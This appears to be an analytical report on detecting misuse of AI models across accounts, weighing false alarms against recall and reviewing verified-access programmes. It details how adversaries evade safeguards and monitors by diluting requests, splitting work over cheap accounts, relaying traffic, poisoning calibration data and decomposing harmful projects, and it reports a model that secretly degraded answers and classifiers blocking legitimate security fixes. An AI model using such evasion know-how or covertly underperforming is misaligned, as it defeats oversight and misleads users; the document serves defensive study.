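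Identifiers needn't reveal a person's name. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that businesses hash each username or email address, converting it into a fixed code, before sending it. OpenAI can then connect one user's requests without receiving the username or address. But the code has to stay the same over time to be useful, so the connected requests still form a history of what one person asked.

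Pooling can also leak information between users. If the system refuses a request only because others have recently sent similar ones, the refusal reveals something about their activity. Khilar warns of such side channels in any statistic that combines all users' queries. Relying on other users' requests also makes a false alarm hard to appeal. Part of the evidence against the administrator is other people's messages, which the company can't show without exposing those people, so the administrator may never learn what to rebut.

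## How adversaries respond to pooling

Pooling depends on two conditions. Related requests must end up in the same group, and that group must look different from groups of ordinary requests. Someone who suspects that a platform pools scores can try to undermine either condition, and there are four main ways to do it:

| Response | Effect on the pooled statistic | Defender's reply | Cost to the adversary |
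|---|---|---|---|
| Diluting misuse with ordinary requests | The group's average moves back towards normal | Use a statistic that dilution changes less, or watch for longer | More requests for each useful answer |
| Splitting misuse over unlinked accounts | Each account supplies too few scores to pool | Pool across accounts, and link accounts by other evidence | Obtaining and replacing accounts |
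| Learning from which requests are blocked | Later requests score lower than earlier ones | Limit retries and make new identities expensive | Failed attempts and lost accounts |
| Shifting the data on which thresholds are set | The threshold rises until misuse counts as normal | Keep an older reference sample that recent traffic can't change | Weeks of waiting |

Some of these countermeasures harm innocent users, because most of them involve keeping longer records, treating new accounts with more suspicion, or using thresholds that no longer fit current traffic.

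### The benign-coordination barrier

A detector that looks for unusual groups will always find some group that scores highest, because ordinary users also behave alike. Students with the same homework deadline ask the same questions, and a company's scripts send requests from one template through several accounts. Khilar calls this obstacle the benign-coordination barrier. The detector can pick out a campaign only when the campaign scores higher than every innocent group active that week.

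If $\psi(G)$ is the detector's score for a group of accounts $G$, and the company tolerates false alarms in a share $\alpha$ of clean weeks, the barrier is the lowest threshold $B$ for which

$$\Pr\left(\max_{G\ \text{benign}} \psi(G) \le B\right) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

Khilar admits that this comes close to restating what a threshold is. It is useful in practice because $B$ depends only on benign traffic, so a company can measure $B$ without having seen a campaign.

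Suppose that in a share $\pi$ of clean weeks, some innocent group behaves exactly as the campaign would. Any rule that catches the campaign with probability $q$ also flags the innocent group with probability $q$, so it raises false alarms in at least a share $\pi q$ of clean weeks. If the company allows false alarms in at most a share $\alpha$ of clean weeks, $q$ can't be higher than $\alpha/\pi$. For example, if such a group appears in one clean week out of ten and the company allows false alarms in 1% of clean weeks, no detector can catch the campaign in more than 10% of the weeks it runs.

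A campaign that differs even slightly from ordinary groups can eventually be detected, because evidence accumulates. The best possible test needs about $\ln(1/\alpha)/D$ weeks to detect it, where $D$ measures how much evidence an average week supplies. For $\alpha$ = 1% the numerator is 4.6, so a campaign with $D$ = 1.5 lasts about three weeks and one with half that $D$ lasts about six. Imitating ordinary users more closely therefore delays detection, and the platform has to keep its records for longer.

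Khilar tested these ideas on weekly WildChat traffic, treating each anonymised internet address as an account. Each simulated campaign was a distillation attempt by 50 colluding accounts, each sending no more requests than a typical user. Khilar developed the detectors on 24 weeks of traffic, then froze them and ran them once on 17 later weeks. The three main detectors caught 86% to 100% of campaigns in which the accounts did not try to blend in, and raised false alarms on about 1.9% of clean samples. Methods that examined each account separately had caught almost no campaigns in the development weeks.

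The first problem was calibration. Thresholds set once on early weeks fired on 12% of later clean weeks instead of the intended 1%, or about six false alarms a year instead of one every two years. The later weeks contained more extreme individual users, and the mix of topics had drifted. Building artificial clean weeks by sampling individual accounts didn't help, because it broke up the groups of similar users that the detector has to tolerate. Khilar got better results by calibrating on whole past weeks and comparing each with the month before it.

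The barrier also changes over time. One measure of how alike ordinary accounts behave, which compares real weeks with weeks in which requests have been shuffled between accounts, rose from 1.14 in the development weeks to 2.22 in the later ones. There are also too few weeks to confirm a 1% target, because a detector with no false alarms in 24 independent weeks could still have a true false-alarm rate of almost 12%.

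### Dilution

Diluting misuse with ordinary requests works against any statistic that averages scores. In the earlier bell-curve example, a group of ten misuse requests, each scoring 1 on average, had a 53% chance of being flagged. If five of the ten are ordinary requests, the group's expected mean falls to 0.5 and the chance of a flag falls to about 7%. To get back to 53%, the platform would have to pool 40 requests, 20 of them misuse. An adversary who makes half of the traffic ordinary therefore gets twice as many harmful answers before facing the same risk, but has to send four times as many requests.

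The platform can respond with a statistic that depends less on the ordinary requests. One option is the sum of a group's highest scores, which works if the individual scores contain some signal. In distillation they often don't, so Khilar used a geometric method. An account's requests shift it away from normal traffic in some direction. If only a share $c$ of the requests belong to the campaign, the shift is $c$ times as large as it would be if they all did, but its direction is the same. A detector that ignores the size of the shifts and looks for many accounts shifted in the same direction should be harder to evade by adding ordinary requests.

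When half of each account's requests were ordinary, the detection rate of Khilar's original method fell from 85% to between 21% and 24% in the development weeks, and to zero in the later weeks. The direction-based method caught 50% to 57% of these diluted campaigns in the later weeks, and 96% in a version of the test that included less active accounts, but it did not catch campaigns built to resemble ordinary traffic as closely as possible.

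Khilar also measured how much evading detection reduces the adversary's gains. A language model with 360 million parameters, which initially solved 3.5% of a set of school maths problems, was trained on the answers that each campaign would have collected. After 3,000 requests without dilution, its score had risen by 10.4 percentage points. When half the requests were ordinary, it rose by 7.6 points, because those requests taught the model nothing about maths. Among the campaigns that evaded every detector, the largest gain was 4.4 points, or 42% of the undiluted gain.

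The 42% figure is fragile because it comes from one small model and one set of 400 problems, where a gain of 4.4 points is about 18 problems. The training answers came from existing datasets and logs, not from a live model. When Khilar used a somewhat larger model that already had most of the skill, 100 examples were enough to elicit it, and dilution caused no measurable loss.

The cost of dilution also depends on the kind of misuse. Distillation needs answers in bulk, so wasting half of them is expensive. Someone who needs only five answers for an attack can surround them with ordinary questions very cheaply, so I expect dilution to be a much smaller burden there. Khilar's experiments don't cover that case.

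### Splitting over accounts

If an adversary spreads ten misuse requests across ten accounts, each account has only one score to pool, and in the bell-curve example the chance of a flag drops from 53% to 1.8% per request. Pooling by cluster can regroup the requests if they resemble each other, which is how the monitor built by Brown and colleagues caught people who reused material under new accounts.

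Real campaigns combine splitting with dilution. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges, sent through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese AI laboratories. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests from its other customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

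Anthropic traced these campaigns largely through evidence other than the content of requests, such as IP addresses, request metadata and, in one case, shared payment methods. It also received information from other companies that had seen the same actors. This suggests that linkage often works against large operations, but the only campaigns reported are those that somebody linked.

Without such evidence, Khilar's detectors performed poorly when colluding accounts were a small share of the population. The 50 colluding accounts first made up between 14% and 50% of the accounts under observation, but they would be 0.05% of a platform with 100,000 accounts. When Khilar reduced their share to 2.5% or less, no detector both kept its false alarms near the target and caught many campaigns. Khilar's best result in larger populations was a 5% false-alarm rate, at which the detector caught between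 53% and all of the undiluted campaigns but at most 10% of the diluted ones.

The detector failed because it stopped finding the colluding group among all the other possible groups. The barrier wasn't the immediate cause, since the group still scored above the threshold in populations of up to 10,000 when Khilar gave the original method the list of colluding accounts. Linkage helps here even when it is incomplete. Starting from 30% of the colluding accounts, Khilar recovered 96% to 100% of them by adding the accounts whose behaviour was most closely related. That test assumed that the platform knew the size of the campaign, which it normally wouldn't.

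A company can also run its own experiment by slowing down a suspected group in randomly chosen weeks and checking whether other accounts become busier in those weeks. Because the weeks are random, changes in ordinary traffic can't bias the result. In Khilar's simulations, this exposed every campaign that moved its work to accounts outside the suspected group. But it also gave a false alarm in 82% to 98% of runs with an innocent team whose software automatically switched accounts. The experiment took twelve weeks, during which the company would have been slowing down some customers who had done nothing wrong.

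The hardest campaigns to detect are relays, which pass on requests from real users. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reports Anthropic's allegation that Moonshot and DeepSeek routed live customer conversations through Claude and trained on the responses. Khilar, drawing on Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes a relay that forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six per account per day. The largest campaign in Anthropic's report sent several hundred requests per account per day, and Anthropic linked its accounts by the one fixed prompt they used.

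If a relay's accounts behave exactly like the users behind them, the limit of $\alpha/\pi$ applies, and no detector that reads only requests can tell the accounts from the users. A relay also has an unlimited supply of natural-looking requests, so the 42% figure has little relevance to it. Real relays, which Khilar did not simulate, may match users less closely, for example because one account mixes the conversations of many people.

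### Shifting the calibration data

A platform that updates its thresholds from recent traffic will come to treat misuse as normal if the misuse enters that traffic gradually. Strict thresholds are the most vulnerable because a few extreme scores determine them. With a target of 1% and a history of 320 samples, the threshold lies near the fourth-highest score, so four contaminated samples can set it. A longer history helps only if less than 1% of it is contaminated.

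When Khilar's simulated campaign grew slowly over the calibration period, detection by the direction-based method fell from 98% to 32% in the later weeks. Detection by the other two methods fell from 80% to 2% and from 89% to zero. Growing slowly mostly delays the adversary, since the campaign collects fewer answers while it is small. Someone who needs a dangerous answer this week can't use this tactic, but a company planning to train a model over several months might.

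Defenders can respond by keeping a reference sample from before the campaign. In the development weeks, this raised detection of the slow campaign from 12% to 44%, but false alarms rose to 5.2%. Because an old sample ignores recent traffic, it resists contamination but also goes out of date. Khilar recommends keeping a frozen sample beside the updated one and checking how the thresholds drift. If the two disagree, someone still has to find out whether a slow campaign or a large new customer is the cause, which the scores alone may not show.

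### Learning from blocks

Each time a platform blocks a request, the user learns something about what the classifier flags. People keep the approaches that worked and drop those that failed, so the classifier's recall on a fixed set of misuse examples overstates its recall a month later.

In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how much adapting helps an attacker. Attackers who never adapted had a median success rate of 47.2%. Those who learned only from which of their own requests got through reached 99.4%, almost the same as attackers who knew in advance how likely each approach was to succeed.

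The platform learns much less from a block than an attacker does. It can't tell from the block alone whether it stopped an attacker or an honest user, so it can't use its own blocks as labels for improving the classifier. Appeals and human review supply some labels, but slowly and for a small, unrepresentative share of cases.

These simulations favoured the attacker because the defence never changed and a failed attempt had no effect on the next one. A real platform can close the account after several blocks, review the pattern, and retrain its classifier. The attacker then loses accounts through repeated failures and leaves evidence behind. Whether that matters depends on how easily the attacker can get another account, which is also central to a more general limit that Sun and colleagues proved.

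### A limit on what any pooling defence can do

The limit concerns harmful projects that an attacker can divide into individually acceptable pieces, combining the answers elsewhere. Sun and colleagues imagined an ideal defender who knows exactly what each request would provide, remembers all past traffic and has unlimited computing power. The only thing this defender doesn't know is which users' answers reach the same attacker. A better classifier or a larger memory therefore can't overcome the limit as long as its premises hold.

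The first premise is that benign users make the same requests as adversaries. Suppose an adversary's project needs pieces A, B and C, which benign users also request for their own reasons. Of the benign requests, 60% are for A, 35% for B and 5% for C. Blocking every request for C would stop the project while blocking the fewest benign requests, 5% of them.

The platform could avoid that problem if it could tell that one person was collecting all three pieces, but the second premise is that accounts can't be linked. Three strangers who each want one piece then leave the same records as one person with three accounts, so any rule has to treat the two cases alike. The records match only if honest requests come from new accounts as often as the attacker's do, since otherwise an account's age would be a clue.

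Finally, people can retry blocked requests. Attackers and honest users each make up to $R$ attempts and stop when one succeeds. Let $\beta$ be the share of honest requests for these pieces that the platform blocks, counting retries. To get $d$, take the necessary piece of each project that the fewest honest users ask for, and add up these pieces' shares of honest demand over all the projects. In the example there is one project and $d$ = 0.05. The attacker's chance of success on the least protected project is then at least

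$$\max\left\{0,\ 1-\frac{\beta}{d\,[R-(R-1)\beta]}\right\}.$$

With one attempt and a limit of 1% on blocked honest requests, the attacker succeeds at least 1 − 0.01/0.05 = 80% of the time. Blocking every request for C would block 5% of honest requests, so the platform can block at most a fifth of requests for C. With five attempts, an honest user whose request for C is blocked will also try five times, and all five blocks count toward the limit. The denominator becomes 0.05 × (5 − 4 × 0.01) = 0.248, and the attacker succeeds at least 96% of the time.

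The increase from 80% to 96% depends on how we count the harm to honest users. At 96%, only about 0.2% of them never get their answer, but each of them has five requests blocked. If the company instead limits the share of honest users who fail on every attempt to 1%, the minimum stays at 80% however often people retry. A company that measures false alarms per request will judge the same defence more harshly than one that measures them per person.

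The table gives the attacker's minimum success when the platform may block 1% of honest requests for the same pieces:

| Value of $d$ | One attempt | Two attempts | Five attempts | Sixteen attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80% | 90% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 50% | 80% | 94% |
| 0.002 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68% |

Since $d$ is a sum over projects, it grows as the company tries to prevent more of them. Sun and colleagues built a test with 91 programming projects, for which $d$ was about 0.175, so even with one attempt the minimum was 94%. A company could do better by trying to stop only some of the projects. Stopping all 91 would have meant losing 17.5% of honest requests, compared with 2.2% for the quarter with the smallest losses. The projects in that quarter may not be the most dangerous ones, however.

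The 1% is also a share of honest requests for the same pieces, which may be a tiny part of all traffic. In one simulation, they were 0.061% of benign requests. In a one-attempt test, a defender who knew exactly what each request provides could stop every attack by blocking about a quarter of these honest requests. At that traffic share, the defender would block 0.0155% of all benign requests, or about 1,550 false alarms a day on the imaginary platform, far fewer than the 10,000 it already has.

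Sun and colleagues warn that such an average understates the burden a defence places on users. The defence would be awful for people who do that kind of work, but a company might reasonably accept that to stop a biological weapon. The theorem shows that the burden falls on a particular group of honest users and that better pattern recognition can't remove it, but it doesn't prove that defence is impossible.

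The experiments with actual defences are weaker evidence. Eight defences, including adaptations of TwinGate and of the monitor from Brown and colleagues, were allowed to flag at most 1% of honest requests for the same pieces and 0.5% of other traffic. On the main test, the best defence within these limits let 97.6% of attacks succeed. But four of the eight relied on a small 2-billion-parameter judge model that processed at most 400 characters of each request, and the TwinGate version processed only the first 64 tokens. Better versions would probably recognise more, though they still could not identify who combines the answers.

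### Where the premises fail

**Honest demand.** The first premise is weakest for projects with a step that almost nobody needs for a legitimate reason. If such a step makes up 0.2% or less of honest requests, the platform can block every request for it and stay within the 1% limit even when everyone tries five times. Some work on dangerous pathogens may include such a step. Computer security probably has few of them, because defenders do much of what attackers do.

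Whether accounts are linkable depends a lot on who the customers are. In the test with 91 projects, Sun and colleagues compared two extremes. When honest requests for each piece came from the same recognisable group and attacks came from new accounts, the platform could stop every one-attempt attack by blocking about 0.8% of honest requests. When honest requests also came from new accounts, it had to block 17.5%. A service that sells to hospitals and banks on long contracts is closer to the first case, and one where anybody can sign up in a minute is closer to the second.

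Retries weaken even the favourable arrangement. With a limit of 1%, the attacker's success rate there rose from zero with one attempt to 37% with two and 92% with sixteen. Treating new accounts as suspicious also harms legitimate new customers, such as students and small businesses. Their false-positive rate could be very high while the average over all customers hardly changed.

A defender with full linkage, who knew which accounts shared their answers, could block only the request that would complete a project. In the tests, this stopped every attack without blocking any honest users. Real linkage is incomplete and sometimes wrong, because people in one office or university share an internet address. Wrongly joining their accounts would make a group of strangers look like one person collecting pieces.

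A company that can't link accounts can still make them expensive to open. The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025) reports on a study of services that sell throwaway phone numbers for receiving verification codes, typically for less than 30 US cents each. At that price, 20,000 numbers cost at most $6,000, which is trivial for a company training a model. An attack split into ten pieces, with five attempts at each and a different account for every attempt, would need 50 numbers, costing at most $15.

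Fake accounts cost more to verify in Japan and Australia because of the price of SIM cards and rules requiring photo identification, according to the University of Cambridge, whose researchers took part in the study. If a usable identity cost $20, the same two operations would cost $400,000, which might deter a laboratory, and $1,000, which would not stop a determined attacker. An honest user pays only once, so identity checks are better targeted than blocking more requests. They still exclude people who have no suitable documents or don't want to hand them over, and an attacker who uses a stolen account avoids the cost.

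In response to the distillation campaigns, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, because people exploited these routes most often to create fraudulent accounts. Verified-access programmes, which give known professionals fewer restrictions, also rely on the scarcity of real identities.

In the table, a retry limit that cuts the number of attempts from sixteen to two would reduce the attacker's minimum success from 94% to 50% when $d$ is 0.01. But a limit on each account does nothing if the attacker can continue from another one, so it works only if the platform also links accounts or makes new identities expensive. It also affects the programmer who rephrases a harmless question after a false alarm. The theorem assumes that honest users retry as persistently as attackers. If most honest users give up after one or two blocks, persistence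 is some evidence of misuse, and a platform could respond more strictly to the fifth attempt than to the first.

The limit assumes that an attacker can take the answers away and combine them freely. A platform can also restrict this without relying on identities, by running an agent's code in its own restricted environment or giving the agent access only to systems the customer is authorised to use. The platform then controls part of what happens after the answer. This helps with some products for programmers, but not when the useful part of the answer is text that anyone can copy.

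## What happens after a flag

The total harm from false alarms is their number multiplied by the average harm each one does. Better rules, thresholds and classifiers reduce the number. A platform can also reduce the average harm by responding to a flag with something milder than a refusal.

Suppose an innocent user loses ten minutes to rephrasing or looking elsewhere after a refusal, but only one minute when a weaker model answers instead. The imaginary platform's 10,000 daily false alarms would then waste about 1,670 hours a day with refusals and 167 with the weaker model. To save as much time by raising the threshold, the platform would have to cut false alarms to 1,000 a day, which would lower recall in the toy model from 90% to 74%.

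Users may not get the full benefit of switching from refusals to a weaker model, because less harmful false alarms justify a lower threshold. If a miss is 1,900 times as bad as a false alarm that leads to a refusal, it is 19,000 times as bad as one that leads to an answer from the weaker model. The best false-positive rate in the toy model then rises from 0.1% to about 0.5%, and recall rises to 96%. Users would lose about 860 hours a day, half as much as with refusals, but would be interrupted five times as often. This assumes that the weaker model's answer is useless to an attacker. If it isn't, each flag prevents less harm and the threshold shouldn't fall as far.

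### Which responses can tolerate many false alarms

| Response | What an innocent user loses | What someone misusing the model still gets |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The answer, and perhaps the rest of a long task | Nothing, except the knowledge that the request was flagged |
| Fallback to a weaker model | The difference between the two models' answers | The weaker model's answer |
| Human review after the answer | Some privacy | The full answer, until someone acts on the review |
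| Warning | A little time and some peace of mind | The full answer, and notice to be more careful |
| Suspension | All work on the platform until an appeal succeeds | Nothing more from that account |

Falling back to a weaker model after a false alarm does little harm if that model can do the job. Fable 5 launched with this kind of fallback, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). OpenAI's systems can also block, slow or reroute a request, according to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide for security customers. But fallback helps little when a task needs the stronger model, and the weaker model's safeguards may also refuse the request. The company also has to check that the weaker model's answers are safe to give, and recheck whenever it upgrades that model.

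A single warning does little harm, but at 1% precision, 99 of every 100 would go to innocent people, who would soon stop reading them. Suspension requires the fewest false alarms, because one mistake can make someone lose weeks of work.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) treats blocks by real-time safeguards separately from penalties for suspected violations. If the company suspects a violation, it may warn the user or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. This separation is sensible because a classifier with a threshold low enough to catch most misuse is far too inaccurate to justify taking away someone's account.

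### Reviewing suspicious requests without blocking them

A flag doesn't have to change the answer. In 2024, AI safety researchers debated a proposal to guard against biological weapons mainly by having people review roughly the most suspicious 0.1% of requests. The company would ban users whose requests turned out to be misuse and report them to the authorities. An innocent user whose request was reviewed would still get the full answer and might never know.

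The proposal assumes that a group without top experts would need hundreds of answers to build a weapon, so the company has to catch only one of the requests in time. The chance of catching at least one grows with the number of requests, just as the chance of a false alarm does in a session. If reviewers see and recognise only 5% of harmful requests, they have a $1-0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%, chance of catching at least one in a project of 100. Recall far too low for blocking individual answers could therefore be enough to catch the people making the requests.

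One objection was that many people might attempt weapons projects. With 200 separate projects, there is about a 70% chance that at least one gets through. The proposed remedy was for the company to set a limit in advance. For example, if more than three investigations into suspected weapons projects were open at once, it would shut the service down or pay for much more review.

Another participant objected that the automated monitors that select what people review were easy to fool, since attacks on similar systems often succeeded half the time or always. The reply was that those attackers could keep trying until something worked, whereas here they would risk a ban with each attempt. Specialists could test this by trying to send about 50 dangerous requests under the same conditions without being caught. Both sides agreed that more robust monitors would make the plan cheaper and more effective.

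The reply depends on banned accounts being expensive to replace. If a banned user can open another account for 30 cents, an attacker can afford to keep experimenting, so the plan needs identity checks.

The 99.4% figure also depends on each request having an independent chance of being caught. But a disguise that works once will probably work again. In the extreme case, the monitor would flag every request from 5% of attackers and none from the rest, and the chance of catching a project would be 5% however many requests it took. The real figure must lie between 5% and 99.4%, and nobody in the debate had data to narrow that range.

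The chance of catching a project also depends on the number of requests. At 5% recall, it is 79% after 30 requests and 23% after five. A third participant worried that a project might need only a few answers from a model better than any human expert. The reply was that a person could screen every request to a narrow system, such as one that designs viruses. Speed is also a problem in 2026, because an AI agent can send 100 requests in an afternoon, and a reviewer who reads the first suspicious one the next morning would be too late.

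Delayed review suits cybercrime better. The 2024 proposal argued that thousands of people already hack for a living, so a model does damage mainly by making their labour cheaper. On that assumption, damage might stay below $100 million as long as fewer than 100,000 harmful requests get through. At 100 cases a day, the imaginary platform would take almost three years to reach that number even if it caught nothing. But today's models can do much more with a single request, so the 100,000 figure is probably far too high.

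### How many reviewers it takes

Let $V$ be the number of requests a day, $q$ the share that people review, $t$ the hours each review takes and $h$ the hours a reviewer can read in a shift. With reviewers working five days out of seven, the company needs

$$N = \frac{V\,q\,t}{h}\times\frac{7}{5}.$$

For the platform's 10 million daily requests and six hours of reading per shift, this gives:

| Share reviewed | 15 seconds each | 2 minutes each | 10 minutes each |
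|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 8 | 39 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 78 | 389 |
| 1% | 97 | 778 | 3,889 |

A critic of the proposal estimated the cost of reading everything by assuming that each request takes 15 seconds to review. At that rate, reviewers paid $5 an hour would cost $6.25 a month for a subscriber who pays $20 a month and sends ten requests a day. But 15 seconds is far too little for a long agent session or a question about viral genetics. If each review took two minutes, a large AI company could easily afford the 78 people needed to review 0.1% of the platform's traffic. If each took ten minutes, the company would need almost 400 people, and it might have more trouble finding that many virologists than paying them.

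The 0.1% in the proposal applied only to a separate biology service. If 1% of the platform's requests went to that service, reviewers would have 100 requests to read each day, and four specialists could spend ten minutes on each.

Reviewing flags from general traffic would be dispiriting. Someone who reviews 180 flags a day at the imaginary platform's precision will find one or two cases of misuse, and the rest will be ordinary work such as debugging code. Axelsson's worry that a security officer will stop looking after too many false alarms applies here. A language model could read the flags first and discard the obvious mistakes, but the reviewers would never see any misuse it wrongly discarded.

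### Suspensions and appeals

Human review alone doesn't prevent wrongful suspensions. Suppose, as before, that reviewers recognise all 90 flagged cases of misuse and wrongly confirm 1% of the 10,000 false alarms. If each request comes from a different account and the platform suspends every account with a confirmed flag, it will suspend 100 innocent customers and 90 guilty ones a day. Requiring a second reviewer to agree would cut the wrongful suspensions from 100 a day to one if the reviewers' mistakes were independent, but two people may well misread a dual-use request in the same way.

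Further review sometimes can't determine whether a user means harm. Life.ru's *Anthropic закрыла учёным доступ к Claude из-за риска создания биооружия* (2026), a Russian article relaying a New York Times report, describes how Anthropic closed the accounts of several scientists whose biological research could have helped someone make a weapon. The company couldn't establish whether the scientists had criminal aims. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that Anthropic also said that month it had found examples of possible use of its systems towards biological weapons, and that this claim met some scepticism.

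Suspending people on such evidence may be right when the possible harm is catastrophic. Even then, the company could first restrict the account to a weaker model for biology and ask for proof of the research. This would let an honest scientist keep working, but it would also warn someone with bad intentions and give them some time.

Appeals shorten wrong suspensions. A company that answers appeals in one day instead of ten cuts the lost time by 90% for people who appeal successfully, even if its classifier gets no more accurate. Appeals are much less useful for a single blocked answer, because few people will spend twenty minutes contesting a block that lost them ten. OpenAI does ask its approved security customers to report clearly defensive requests that its safeguards block, along with the exact message, the time, the request's ID and a redacted description of the task. These reports come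 too late to help with the blocked task, but they can be used to correct labels on examples for future training.

### Verified access for security work

Companies can also check who a customer is in advance and relax the safeguards for those they approve. This changes the base rate. If misuse is 100 times rarer among approved customers than on the whole platform, a flag from the classifier in the first example raises the odds of misuse to only about 1 to 11,000, compared with 1 to 111 for everyone else, so it makes sense to block approved customers much less.

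The reduction in false alarms depends on how many people join the approval program. In the earlier example, security workers triggered 5,000 of the platform's 10,000 daily false alarms. If approved customers accounted for half of those 5,000, relaxing the safeguards for them could remove at most 2,500 false alarms a day.

Anthropic's programme has three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gave these terms in early December:

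| Tier | Work it is meant for | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether vulnerabilities are real | Organisations, and individuals on paid plans | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, but running late |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

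Approved customers can use Claude Mythos as well as Opus and Sonnet models, with cyber safeguards adjusted to their tier. Denial-of-service attacks, extortion and physical damage remain prohibited in every tier, and the biology safeguards don't change.

Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply a registration number and confirm that they use certain security controls, such as replacing API keys at least every seven days. For Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, and provide evidence such as a redacted test report. The US government helps review applications for Specialized Access.

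The security controls are there because accounts with relaxed safeguards are more valuable to steal. Identity checks can't prevent an approved employee from misusing the model, so monitoring continues. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), a September approval letter, limits the adjustment to the uses described in the application and reserves the right to revoke it.

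Anthropic's July list of benign uses included incident response and malware analysis. But in the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic warned that safety classifiers might interrupt malware analysis and invited affected professionals to apply. For them, verification is partly a way to avoid false positives, and they have to prove who they are to do work that the company never meant to prohibit.

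The October version also said that Anthropic may reject an organisation if it cannot confirm what the organisation does, or if it worries that a government could compel the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is now part of a product suite called Daybreak, which has two tiers. Individuals can apply only for Daybreak Blue, which covers defensive work such as malware analysis. Daybreak Red, which covers vulnerability research and authorised attacks on one's own systems, is for organisations. OpenAI promises "reduced refusals" on certain models, but only when the customer switches Daybreak on for a request. With Blue alone, the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards, so approved individuals have to use an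 older model to get fewer refusals.

Individuals need a paid plan, a physical security key and an identity check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that an outside company, Persona, runs the check, which covers a government ID and other signals such as the condition of the applicant's device.

### Verified access for biology

Biologists have fewer options. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, from August, offered verified heads of academic and nonprofit laboratories a team plan, and any researcher could apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project. Neither offer relaxed the safeguards on professional biology. Anthropic was building a separate Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos access* lets organisations sign up to hear whether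 they may be eligible, but does not specify what they would have to prove.

OpenAI's *Trusted access for life sciences* requires applicants to show their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply on their organisation's behalf. They also need a biological research purpose that fits the institution's mission. This should work well for university virologists but badly for independent researchers, whose requests may be just as harmless, because they have no institution to confirm it.

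### Complaints about verification

*Fuck your AI safeguards* (November 2026), a blog post by the engineer ./techtipsy, makes most of the common objections. Claude Code found a small security flaw in the engineer's own product, but the safeguards stopped it partway through the fix. The engineer didn't want to wait several business days for approval, hand over a passport or give up control of how long Anthropic kept the data. GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, confirmed and fixed the flaw instead.

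Anthropic says nobody needs verification to patch a known issue, so the block was probably a false alarm. The engineer also wanted to test whether published attack code would work against the product, which is closer to what Defense Access is for. The complaint about waiting holds even under the current two-day target, because two days is far too long to wait for a one-line fix. The engineer also argued that criminals can use unrestricted models, but this holds only where those models are as capable.

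Verification systems also make mistakes. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher described passing the identity check but repeatedly failing to get access. A teammate got in after several attempts. OpenAI's staff replied that they couldn't override or explain the result, and that the programme allowed no retries or appeals. The researcher said Anthropic's programme had approved them instantly.

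OpenAI now lets applicants try again if the verification page offers another attempt, but support staff still can't override a decision. OpenAI also admits that a technical error wrongly removed Daybreak Blue from some individuals, who had to reapply with no guarantee of getting their access back. A company that uses verification to remedy classifier mistakes also needs a way to correct errors in verification, and OpenAI's was inadequate.

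Data retention is harder to fix because the company needs records to catch approved customers who misuse their access. Anthropic requires retention for everyone in its programme except organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos. OpenAI's approval doesn't include an exemption. According to Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards*, zero data retention was off for requests to Anthropic's cyber-verified models through Cursor's programming tool.

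For Mythos-class models, Anthropic normally deletes data after 30 days, but it can keep anything its automated safety systems flag. A false positive can therefore reduce privacy as well as waste time, because an innocent request may stay on file longer. Anthropic plans to offer a system that runs the automated monitoring on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. That would help large organisations, but an independent researcher may not have that infrastructure.

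### The dispute over hidden safeguards

Fable 5 launched on June 9 with one safeguard that users weren't supposed to notice. If a request seemed to be "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models, the system would make the answer less effective. The launch documents disclosed the practice in general, but users would not be told when it affected a particular answer. Understanding AI inferred that Anthropic was worried about rivals, especially in China, using Claude to build competing models.

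Critics reacted angrily, saying that academics could no longer trust their measurements of the model or use it for public-interest research. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that a model that secretly becomes less intelligent is misaligned by definition. Late the next evening, Anthropic announced that flagged requests in this category would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did. Software using the API would receive a reason for the refusal.

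Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduced Anthropic's explanation for first using a hidden safeguard. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, and Anthropic chose it to release the model quickly "with very few false positives". The company called this the wrong trade-off and apologised. If its reasoning was right, switching to a visible safeguard would cause more false alarms, at least until Anthropic refined it. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

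Anthropic's original argument has some merit, because attackers learn from blocks and a company that hides them needs a smaller safety margin. But the argument is based on the number of false alarms and leaves out the harm each one does. A researcher who gets a refusal loses a few minutes, whereas one who follows deliberately poor advice about training a model might waste days of computing. If a hidden mistake does 100 times as much harm as a visible one, the hidden safeguard does more harm overall unless it makes fewer than a hundredth as many mistakes.

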